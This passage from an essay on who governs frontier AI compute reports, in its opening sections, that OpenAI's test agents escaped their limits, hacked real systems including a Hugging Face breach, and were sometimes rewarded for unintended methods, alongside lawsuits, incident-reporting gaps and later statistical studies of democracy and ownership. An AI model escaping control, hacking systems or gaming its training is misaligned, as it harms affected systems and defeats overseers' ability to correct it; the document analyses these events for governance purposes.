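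OpenAI paused without a regulator's order and without its main rivals doing the same. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But both Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the simplest race models, in which no company would slow down alone. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI continued other work. In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, had warned that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger limits. Each company can decide for itself when to pause and for how long.

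### Who could compel a correction

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Officials said the incident fell below the law's threshold, and KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that European rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents. It adds that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies that caused or suffered them.

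Britain had even less power to intervene. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous work.

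State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, therefore turned to general laws that predate AI. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's public admission (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general joined a coalition of states demanding more transparency from the company. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The attorneys general of Alabama and Iowa are Republicans and California's is a Democrat, so the pressure on OpenAI came from both parties.

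California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and endangering people by developing models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

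The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 each from the company and the foundation behind it for every violation of a law on unfair business practices. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every user a misleading statement reached. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, but it could be years away.

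### Quick action and selective disclosure

Defenders of private control can point out that OpenAI contained the problem in a day, announced a pause in four weeks and published a detailed account in five. California filed a lawsuit almost four months after OpenAI's admission. A regulator moving at that pace could not have helped while the agents were attacking.

Critics can point to the other 53 or more incidents. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI volunteered about a third of what it told investigators, and a state used its legal powers to obtain the rest. The proportion could be misleading, because companies and prosecutors may disagree about what counts as losing control, and nobody has published a comparable count for OpenAI's competitors. No court has yet tested the allegation. But outsiders can argue about the number only because an official had the power to demand an answer.

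Publicity may also explain some of the speed. In May and June, when only OpenAI knew that its agents were escaping their limits, it kept the tests running. It paused training after Hugging Face announced a breach and the story became public. The July incident was also much more serious, so we can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the damage. In September, OpenAI paused before the public knew of any problem, which suggests that it had learned something. But by then it was under investigation and had good reason to expect that the incident would come out.

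OpenAI has kept the final say over disclosure. Its November safeguards let employees flag incidents for possible publication, and disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. It has also asked governments to bind the whole industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Stigler's warning that rules can keep out competitors applies here, but a binding rule would also remove the disadvantage that OpenAI accepted when it paused alone.

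### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can often detect an error before outsiders do, but this helps correct it only if they can report it without losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the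 job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that holds dangerous models has to control who shares information about them, and researchers can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers did so, because OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment. Either way, three employees lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator, and some of their colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

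Legal protection for employees who report problems is narrow. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. An employee worried about a smaller failure, such as the message board in May, might have no protected way to tell anyone outside the company. The Commons committee also listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in British law.

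### The National Security Agency's request

A government can influence how companies use their compute without passing a law or going to court. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the agency wanted further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

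OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause.

Keeping a newly discovered weakness secret until engineers can fix it is reasonable, but the request seems to have concerned a whole field of research, which Congress could have discussed without revealing any particular flaw. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

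The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps protect American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, which is easier when weaknesses go unfixed. In 2017 attackers locked computers around the world using a leaked NSA hacking tool. The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software that the agency had reportedly known about for years before telling the company.

The president can dismiss the NSA's director, and congressional committees oversee the agency in secret, so its request was subject to some accountability. But voters learned about it from a newspaper, and neither the agency nor the companies had to explain in public what they had agreed. This is closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's relationship with the Joint Committee than to a regulator's published order. It also shows that private companies and the executive branch can share concentrated control. A few company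 executives and government officials may decide together what a large amount of compute should not be used for, even if no law gives them that joint power.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters have had more direct influence over where companies put their chips. Neighbours often object to data centres over noise, water use, pollution and electricity bills. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre. The developer then redesigned the cooling system to use much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits. The vote seems to have improved the design, but it didn't stop the project or give Tucson any say over how the chips would be used.

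Votes can also affect who pays for the energy data centres use. In November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two members of the state commission that regulates electricity rates, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were an issue. Two months later OpenAI announced its *Stargate Community* plan (2026). It promised to cover its own energy costs so that its data centres would not raise local electricity prices, and to draw up a plan for each site with the local community. These are useful concessions, but residents would need a contract or a utility regulator's ruling to enforce them.

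None of these commitments covers how a company uses the compute. Residents of Memphis objected to the gas turbines that powered Colossus 1, and the county health department had to decide whether to permit them. But when xAI later rented the entire data centre to Anthropic, the city had no vote on the new tenant or its models. A council would also struggle to control use, because an operator can move a training run to another state without moving any chips.

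Local opposition could still reduce total compute if enough places refused new data centres. That would be a crude way to govern AI, because it would block medical research as well as dangerous training runs. It would also favour the concerns of people who live near data centres over those of everyone else the models affect.

State elections have a wider reach, because governors and legislators can regulate AI developers, as California did with SB 53, as well as change tax breaks and building rules. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 covered 36 governorships, most state legislatures and seats on some utility commissions. Californians also voted for attorney general, and that office sued OpenAI 13 days later. But voters also consider schools, crime and taxes when they fill these offices, so the results give the winners little guidance about how to regulate AI.

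### Checking the companies' claims

The right to question a developer is of limited use to people who can't test the developer's answers. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about 40% of the $1 million in credits that OpenAI offered to the entire National AI Research Resource pilot.

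Finding out why the agents behaved as they did would take far more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data and repeating some of the training to see how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI's own inquiry found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, but few universities or public agencies have enough chips to check that explanation this way on a frontier model, even if OpenAI gave them the data.

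A public cluster such as CalCompute could provide some of the capacity, but moving closed models onto it would increase the risk of theft. A regulator could instead require each developer to reserve some of its own compute for outside investigators. One per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the capacity of the American pilot. The developer would still own the machines, so investigators would need a legal guarantee that it could not interfere with their work or cut off their access because it disliked the results.

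## What large statistical studies show, and why compute is hard to test

OpenAI's response to its incidents in the summer of 2026 is a single case, and we can't observe what would have happened with someone else in charge. Economists and political scientists get around this problem by comparing many cases. Their largest studies follow countries as they become more or less democratic, or public services as they move from public to private ownership.

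### Democracy and national income

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It classes each country as democratic or not in each year, and counts 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. It estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% over the next 25 years.

The main difficulty is that countries don't become democratic at random. On average, their GDP dips shortly before the change. Suppose a slump reduces output from 100 to 95, a democracy replaces the ruler, and output then returns to 100, as it would have anyway. Someone who simply compared output before and after the change would attribute growth of more than 5% to democracy.

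Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with the dip in several ways. In their main model, they predicted each country's GDP from its GDP in the previous four years and attributed to democracy only what this didn't explain. Another method gave more weight to non-democracies whose recent GDP resembled that of countries about to democratise, and estimated that democracy raised GDP by 20% to 25%. They also used regional waves of democratisation, because a wave that starts in neighbouring countries is less likely to result from a country's own economic prospects. This method estimated a gain of about 25%. But neighbours can also share economic shocks, and the researchers could only partly separate these from the political ones.

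#### How the estimate shrinks

In the main model, democracy adds about 0.79% to GDP in the first year and keeps pushing it up. Each year a country also loses 3.7% of any gap between its GDP and its usual path. The gap stops growing when the gain equals the loss:

0.79% = 3.7% × gap, so the gap is about 21%

This model assumes parallel trends, meaning that all countries would grow at the same long-run rate if nothing else changed. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, used the same data but let countries differ in how much they gain from worldwide technical progress. This required longer records, so they dropped 27 countries. Dropping them made almost no difference by itself.

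| What the model allows | Countries | First-year effect | Share of gap lost each year | Long-run effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends (original study) | 175 | 0.79% | 3.7% | 21% | 7% to 35% |
| Parallel trends, longer records only | 148 | 0.77% | 3.6% | 22% | 7% to 36% |
| Different trends | 148 | 0.95% | 16% | 5.8% | −1% to 13% |
| Different trends and speeds of adjustment | 148 | 1.3% | 22% | 5.9% | 0% to 12% |
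| The same, with a separate effect of democracy in each country | 73 | 1.5% | 35% | 4.3% | −2% to 10% |

The first-year effect doesn't shrink, but the long-run effect does because countries return to their own path four to ten times as fast. The last three ranges all reach zero, so democracy may have had no lasting effect on income, but those ranges also include gains of 10%. A model this flexible may count a slow benefit of democracy as part of a country's trend.

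Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, also let trends differ, but used 38 countries that were never democratic during the period to estimate what would have happened without democracy. The average gain from democracy was 10%, which was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance if democracy had no effect), but it varied widely between countries. Eberhardt then tested how much data had to be left out to make the results insignificant. Leaving out 3% to 7% of the observations was enough for Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates based on regional waves, while Eberhardt's own estimate stayed significant until about a third of the data was removed.

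#### A reversal since 2001

Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, found instead that between 2001 and 2019, a country one standard deviation more democratic than another (about the difference between Mexico and Denmark) grew 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Growth in lights at night showed a similar pattern, so the result doesn't come from the inflated figures that Martinez found in autocracies. Narita thinks many democracies turned to populism and protectionism, and then invested and traded less. A public compute programme would also invest too little if voters were too short-sighted to pay for chips that took years to produce results.

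The estimate seems too large to take literally. The United States and China are about three standard deviations apart on the index, so the estimate implies that democracy accounts for more than six percentage points of the difference in their annual growth. That is most of the actual difference, which leaves little to be explained by China starting the century much poorer and being able to copy existing technology.

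Narita's method relies on historical causes of democracy, such as how many European settlers died in a colony, which legal system it inherited and whether its people speak a European language. The method works only if these causes affect recent growth solely through democracy, but a widely spoken European language could easily help trade directly. Narita got similar results with techniques that tolerate some invalid causes, but these techniques offer less protection if most of the causes are invalid. The study also lacked the statistical power to tell whether *becoming* more democratic slows growth.

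*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) separates hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, from democracies and autocracies in about 170 countries. It finds that hybrid regimes reduced GDP per head by about 20%. An AI company with a weak regulator is not a hybrid state, but the result is a reason not to assume that every small step towards accountability brings a small improvement.

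#### How much the data can detect

Pooled studies find a small positive link between democracy and economic growth. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, in *Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, combined 188 studies covering 36 years of research and found that democracy has a positive direct effect on growth. Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combined 1,841 estimates published since 2000. The average correlation between democracy and growth, after allowing for other factors, was between 0.02 and 0.03. Squaring the correlation gives democracy's share of the remaining variation in growth, which is about 0.1% or less. Growth is so erratic that even a worthwhile effect could produce a correlation this small.

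There may be too few countries to learn much more. Doucette (2024) tested this in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* by attaching real histories of democracy to the GDP records of randomly chosen countries, which removed any true connection between them. Doucette then added an effect of known size and checked how often the standard method found it, repeating this 10,000 times for each size. With about 180 countries and two centuries of data, democracy had to make countries roughly 16% richer for the method to detect the effect 80% of the time. With 75 countries, it had to make them 24% richer.

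Such weak tests also overestimate the effects they detect. Doucette puts the typical estimate at about 9%. If that were the true effect, the standard method would detect it just over a third of the time. Only estimates above about 11% would count as significant, and those would average about 15%. Journals that prefer significant results would therefore publish mostly overestimates, even if every researcher was careful and honest.

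#### Infant mortality

Infant mortality is closer than GDP to what Sen had in mind when he argued that elections make rulers protect people. It is also harder to study by comparing countries. Doucette notes that it varies less than income and that studies of it probably lack statistical power too.

Surveys of individual families offer a way around this. The economist Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) used surveys of mothers in sub-Saharan Africa to compare babies born before and after their country became democratic, including babies with the same mother. Comparing siblings removes the effect of lasting differences between families, such as wealth or education. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12% of its average level, and better public health services seemed to explain the fall more than higher incomes did. Even with thousands of births, the study covers only a few dozen countries,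 and something else may have changed in each country at the same time as its government. The study also had to adjust for siblings' birth order and their mother's age at each birth.

### What happens when a leader dies

An average can hide how much outcomes depend on who is in charge, which matters more for AI than the average does. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, comparing economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy, unlike that of most elections and coups.

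If leaders made no difference, growth would still change by chance. It changed more than that. The variance of the changes, which is the square of their standard deviation, was 1.312 times as large as chance would produce. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which gives

Effect of leader quality = √((1.312 − 1) × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

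for a leader one standard deviation better than another. The 5 is the number of years in each period, and the formula assumes that a successor's quality has nothing to do with the predecessor's. Among autocrats the ratio was 1.621, so the effect was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, and the largest effects among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

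On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards, but other countries did worse under the next leader. The study suggests that checks on leaders narrow the range of results, but it doesn't show that they improve the average.

A narrower range of results would be valuable if the worst ones are irreversible. Suppose the quality of controllers is normally distributed with the same average under two arrangements, but with a standard deviation of 1 point in the first and 2 in the second. If disaster follows whenever quality falls more than 3 points below the average, the chance of disaster is 0.13% in the first and 6.7% in the second, about 50 times as high. The second arrangement also produces brilliant controllers more often, but they can't undo irreversible harm.

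#### A fragile result

Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, point out that only 22 of the leaders who died were democrats, so the study could easily have missed an effect among them. They also report that Johnson and colleagues repeated the test in 2013 with a revised edition of the same GDP database and found that democratic leaders mattered and autocrats did not, the reverse of the original result.

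Easterly and Pennings borrowed a method that education researchers use to separate a teacher's skill from the luck of having a good class. It shrinks each leader's record towards the average, and does so more when growth is erratic. The estimated quality of leaders varied as much among autocrats as among democrats in one GDP database, but more among autocrats in another. A later version, *Leader Value Added*, found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that leaders in non-democracies were no more likely to have one. A leader's average growth rate was almost useless as a measure of what the leader had contributed.

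In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping each leader's years in office together, and checked whether the real order fitted the economy's ups and downs better than the shuffled ones. It did, and the difference was larger in autocracies. So two of the three methods support the original finding, and the third doesn't clearly contradict it.

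The same test found little evidence that chief executives affect how well their companies perform. This is some evidence against the view that the character of an AI company's leader matters a great deal. But a company's performance is a poor guide to its safety, and most chief executives answer to a board that can dismiss them, a check that a founder with a controlling share of the votes doesn't face.

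### What changes when the owner changes

The best-known study of ownership is *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004). In the 1990s Argentina privatised the local water companies that served about 30% of its municipalities, and the study compares places that privatised with places that didn't, or did so later. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. For example, if child mortality fell by 15% in places that privatised and by 10% elsewhere, the estimated effect of privatisation would be the extra fall of 5 percentage points.

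The data covered 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999, according to da Rosa Paula's *The privatization of the basic sanitation sector can help combat child mortality*. According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Water of Life* (2005), child mortality fell 8% where water services were privatised and 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not. A general improvement in health care or incomes is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would have reduced those deaths too.

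The study supports a narrower conclusion than is often drawn from it. Argentina began privatising after hyperinflation and large deficits had left the government unable to pay its bills, so the study partly compares public utilities short of money with private ones that had new money to invest. The private operators also worked under contracts with public authorities. In 2006, after long disputes over prices and investment, the government cancelled the largest contract, in Buenos Aires, and gave the service to a new state company. Elected officials decided to privatise, set the terms and took the service back, so in that sense public control never stopped.

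Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner (2010) combined the statistical studies of water distribution and waste collection and found no systematic evidence that private production was cheaper. The results depended on the service, the period and the policies in place, including whether companies had to compete. This is consistent with the Argentine study, because an owner can save lives by connecting more homes without lowering the cost of each litre.

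### Two groups of studies, two questions

The studies of democracy examine the effects of who can remove a country's rulers, and mostly leave out who owns its companies. The studies of water and waste compare different owners under the same voters and politicians. It is therefore a mistake to treat the water study as evidence against accountable control, or the growth study as evidence for public ownership.

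Neither question is quite the same as the one about compute. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy raises income through more investment, economic reform, better schooling and health care, and less unrest. A public board that decided who could use a data centre would affect few of these. The comparison of elected and appointed utility regulators is closer to the compute question, but it measured electricity prices rather than safety.

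### Why compute is harder still

No democracy has run frontier compute, so researchers can't measure its effects directly. Even if one did, they would struggle to tell whether it produced better outcomes than concentrated control.

Selection bias makes the effect of a government takeover hard to measure, because governments seldom take over a technology at an ordinary moment. A state might seize an AI laboratory after a year with unusually many accidents. The number would probably have fallen anyway, so the takeover would look more effective than it was. A takeover during a race with a rival state would look worse than it was, because any owner would cut corners then. Adjusting for these conditions statistically requires other laboratories that faced them and stayed private, and there may be none.

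Five American developers account for most frontier work, which is too few for a reliable statistical comparison. If a government took over one of them at random, that developer would have a one-in-five chance of having the best safety record even if the takeover had no effect. Even with five public and five private developers, the difference between the groups would have to be about two standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a difference that large, a typical developer in the better group would outperform about 98% of the other group.

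Long records can partly make up for having few cases. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) applies the method to two countries, Benin and Togo, over nearly 60 years. They were about equally democratic until 1990, after which Benin became more democratic and its economy pulled ahead. But a long record can't rule out that some other lasting change in one of the countries caused the gap. Frontier AI has no long record, and a developer's methods in 2026 have little in common with those it used in 2020.

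Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of democracy covers a "bundle of institutions", including competitive elections and limits on executive power. These tend to improve together, so they can't say which of them raises income. The effects of compute control are hard to separate for the same reason, because a national project would probably change the owner, increase secrecy and remove competitors all at once. Those three features can combine in eight ways, and frontier compute has so far existed in only one of them, with private owners, a good deal of secrecy and several competitors. Whether the public can overrule the controllers is a fourth feature, which brings the total to 16 combinations.

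Public and private AI developers are hard to compare because they borrow from each other. Private companies build on public research, as they did with the internet, and public teams use private inventions, as the Swiss team did when it trained Apertus on Nvidia's chips. If a public laboratory published a better way to test models, private laboratories would copy it and everyone's safety would improve. A comparison of public and private laboratories would then show no difference and miss the benefit.

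The disasters people fear most may be too rare to appear in the data. If five developers work for four years without a catastrophe, those 20 developer-years are still compatible with an annual risk as high as 14% per developer. Suppose the true annual risk per developer were 2% under one arrangement and 1% under another. A study would need about 2,300 developer-years under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five developers under each, that would take 460 years.

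### Studies that could help

Researchers can't fix all of this, but governments could make some parts of the question testable at little cost.

#### Common incident reports

Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so comparing arrangements by their near misses takes far less data. If each developer averaged two a year under one arrangement and one a year under another, about 24 developer-years under each, or roughly five years with five developers, would be enough to detect the difference. This assumes that the incidents are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same faulty software caused several.

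Every developer would have to use the same definition and record the dates when the error started, when someone detected it, when those in charge decided what to do and when the harm stopped. With these dates, researchers could replace the invented numbers in the formula for time to correction with real ones. Reports would also have to state how much compute or use they cover, since a developer that runs ten times as many agents should expect more errors. Inspectors could check a random sample of logs at each company to find out how much its reports leave out.

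Fewer near misses don't guarantee fewer disasters. A developer might eliminate small errors but remain exposed to a rare failure of a different kind.

#### Laws that start at different times

When states or countries pass similar laws in different years, researchers can compare those that have acted with those that haven't yet. This works best for local matters, such as electricity prices near data centres. It works badly for model safety, because a developer that changes its tests to satisfy California changes them for everyone, so the other states no longer provide a comparison. The comparison can also mislead because states may legislate after something has already gone wrong there. Doucette found that most of the newer methods for studying changes made at different times need even more data than the standard one.

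An inspectorate could avoid part of the problem by visiting sites in random order. If it had 60 large data centres to inspect and could reach only 30 in the first year, the other 30 would serve as the comparison. A study of that size could detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in, say, the number of security faults found by a later audit. That is a large effect, but the first inspection of a neglected site might well produce one. Because the inspectors would answer to elected officials, the study would directly test a small part of democratic accountability.

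#### Just above and below the line

Public programmes that score applications already produce data that researchers could use to estimate the effect of computing time. Suppose reviewers mark proposals out of 100 and give computing time to those that score at least 70. Teams that score 69 and 70 are probably almost equally good, so a jump in later results at the cutoff would suggest that the computing time caused it. Researchers could make this comparison with past applications if the programme had kept the scores of those it rejected.

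The comparison fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores to reach the cutoff, which would produce an unusually large number of scores of exactly 70. It also provides little evidence about the best teams, who may gain more or less from extra compute than those near the cutoff. Because only applicants near the cutoff are informative, this design typically needs several times as many applicants as a lottery.

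#### A lottery for computing time

The National Science Foundation could get the clearest answer by holding a lottery among qualified applicants for its pilot, because the winners and losers would be alike on average, even in ways nobody had thought to measure. If the programme couldn't serve everyone anyway, applicants as a group would lose nothing, and the losers could go first the following year.

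The number of teams needed in each group depends on *d*, the difference in standard deviations that the study should be able to detect:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Teams in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
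| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Suppose teams produce an average of five useful results over two years, with a standard deviation of four. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would then be 0.8 of a result per team. Detecting it would take about 400 winners and 400 losers, which a programme the size of the American pilot could support. The pilot's roughly 5,000 chips would give each winner the equivalent of about 12 chips running all year.

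Some teams that lost the draw would get compute elsewhere. If a quarter of them rented as much computing time as the winners received, the measured difference would shrink from 0.2 to 0.15, and the study would need about 700 teams in each group. The organisers would therefore have to record all the compute each team used and track the losers as carefully as the winners. They should also publish their measures of success before the draw, so that nobody could choose a favourable one afterwards.

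#### Testing who decides

A lottery of this kind measures the effect of access to compute. It provides no evidence about who should govern compute, because the same agency runs the programme for winners and losers. A company could run the same kind of lottery for time on its own machines and might well get the same result.

To test governance, a programme would have to vary who decides. It could randomly assign each application to a panel of expert reviewers, a panel of randomly chosen citizens advised by experts, or a single official, and give all three the same amount of computing time to award. Researchers could then compare what the chosen projects achieved, how evenly each decision-maker shared the time, and how quickly each stopped projects that were going wrong.

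The study would need more than one panel of each kind, because otherwise a difference might come from the particular people on a panel. Suppose each panel handled 20 applications, and 5% of the variation in results depended on which panel made the decision. The study would then need nearly twice as many applications to detect a difference of 0.2, or about 40 panels of each kind. That is expensive but possible, and a public programme could begin with fewer panels and add more each year.

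Even this experiment would involve modest sums and decisions made without time pressure. How well a citizens' panel or an official allocates computing time might not predict how well they would handle an emergency, such as deciding whether to halt a training run worth billions of dollars. Regulators could rehearse such emergencies with developers, varying who has the authority to order a halt and timing the response. But participants would know that nothing was at stake, so a rehearsal would show little about how often people in charge refuse to halt a run when they have a great deal to lose.
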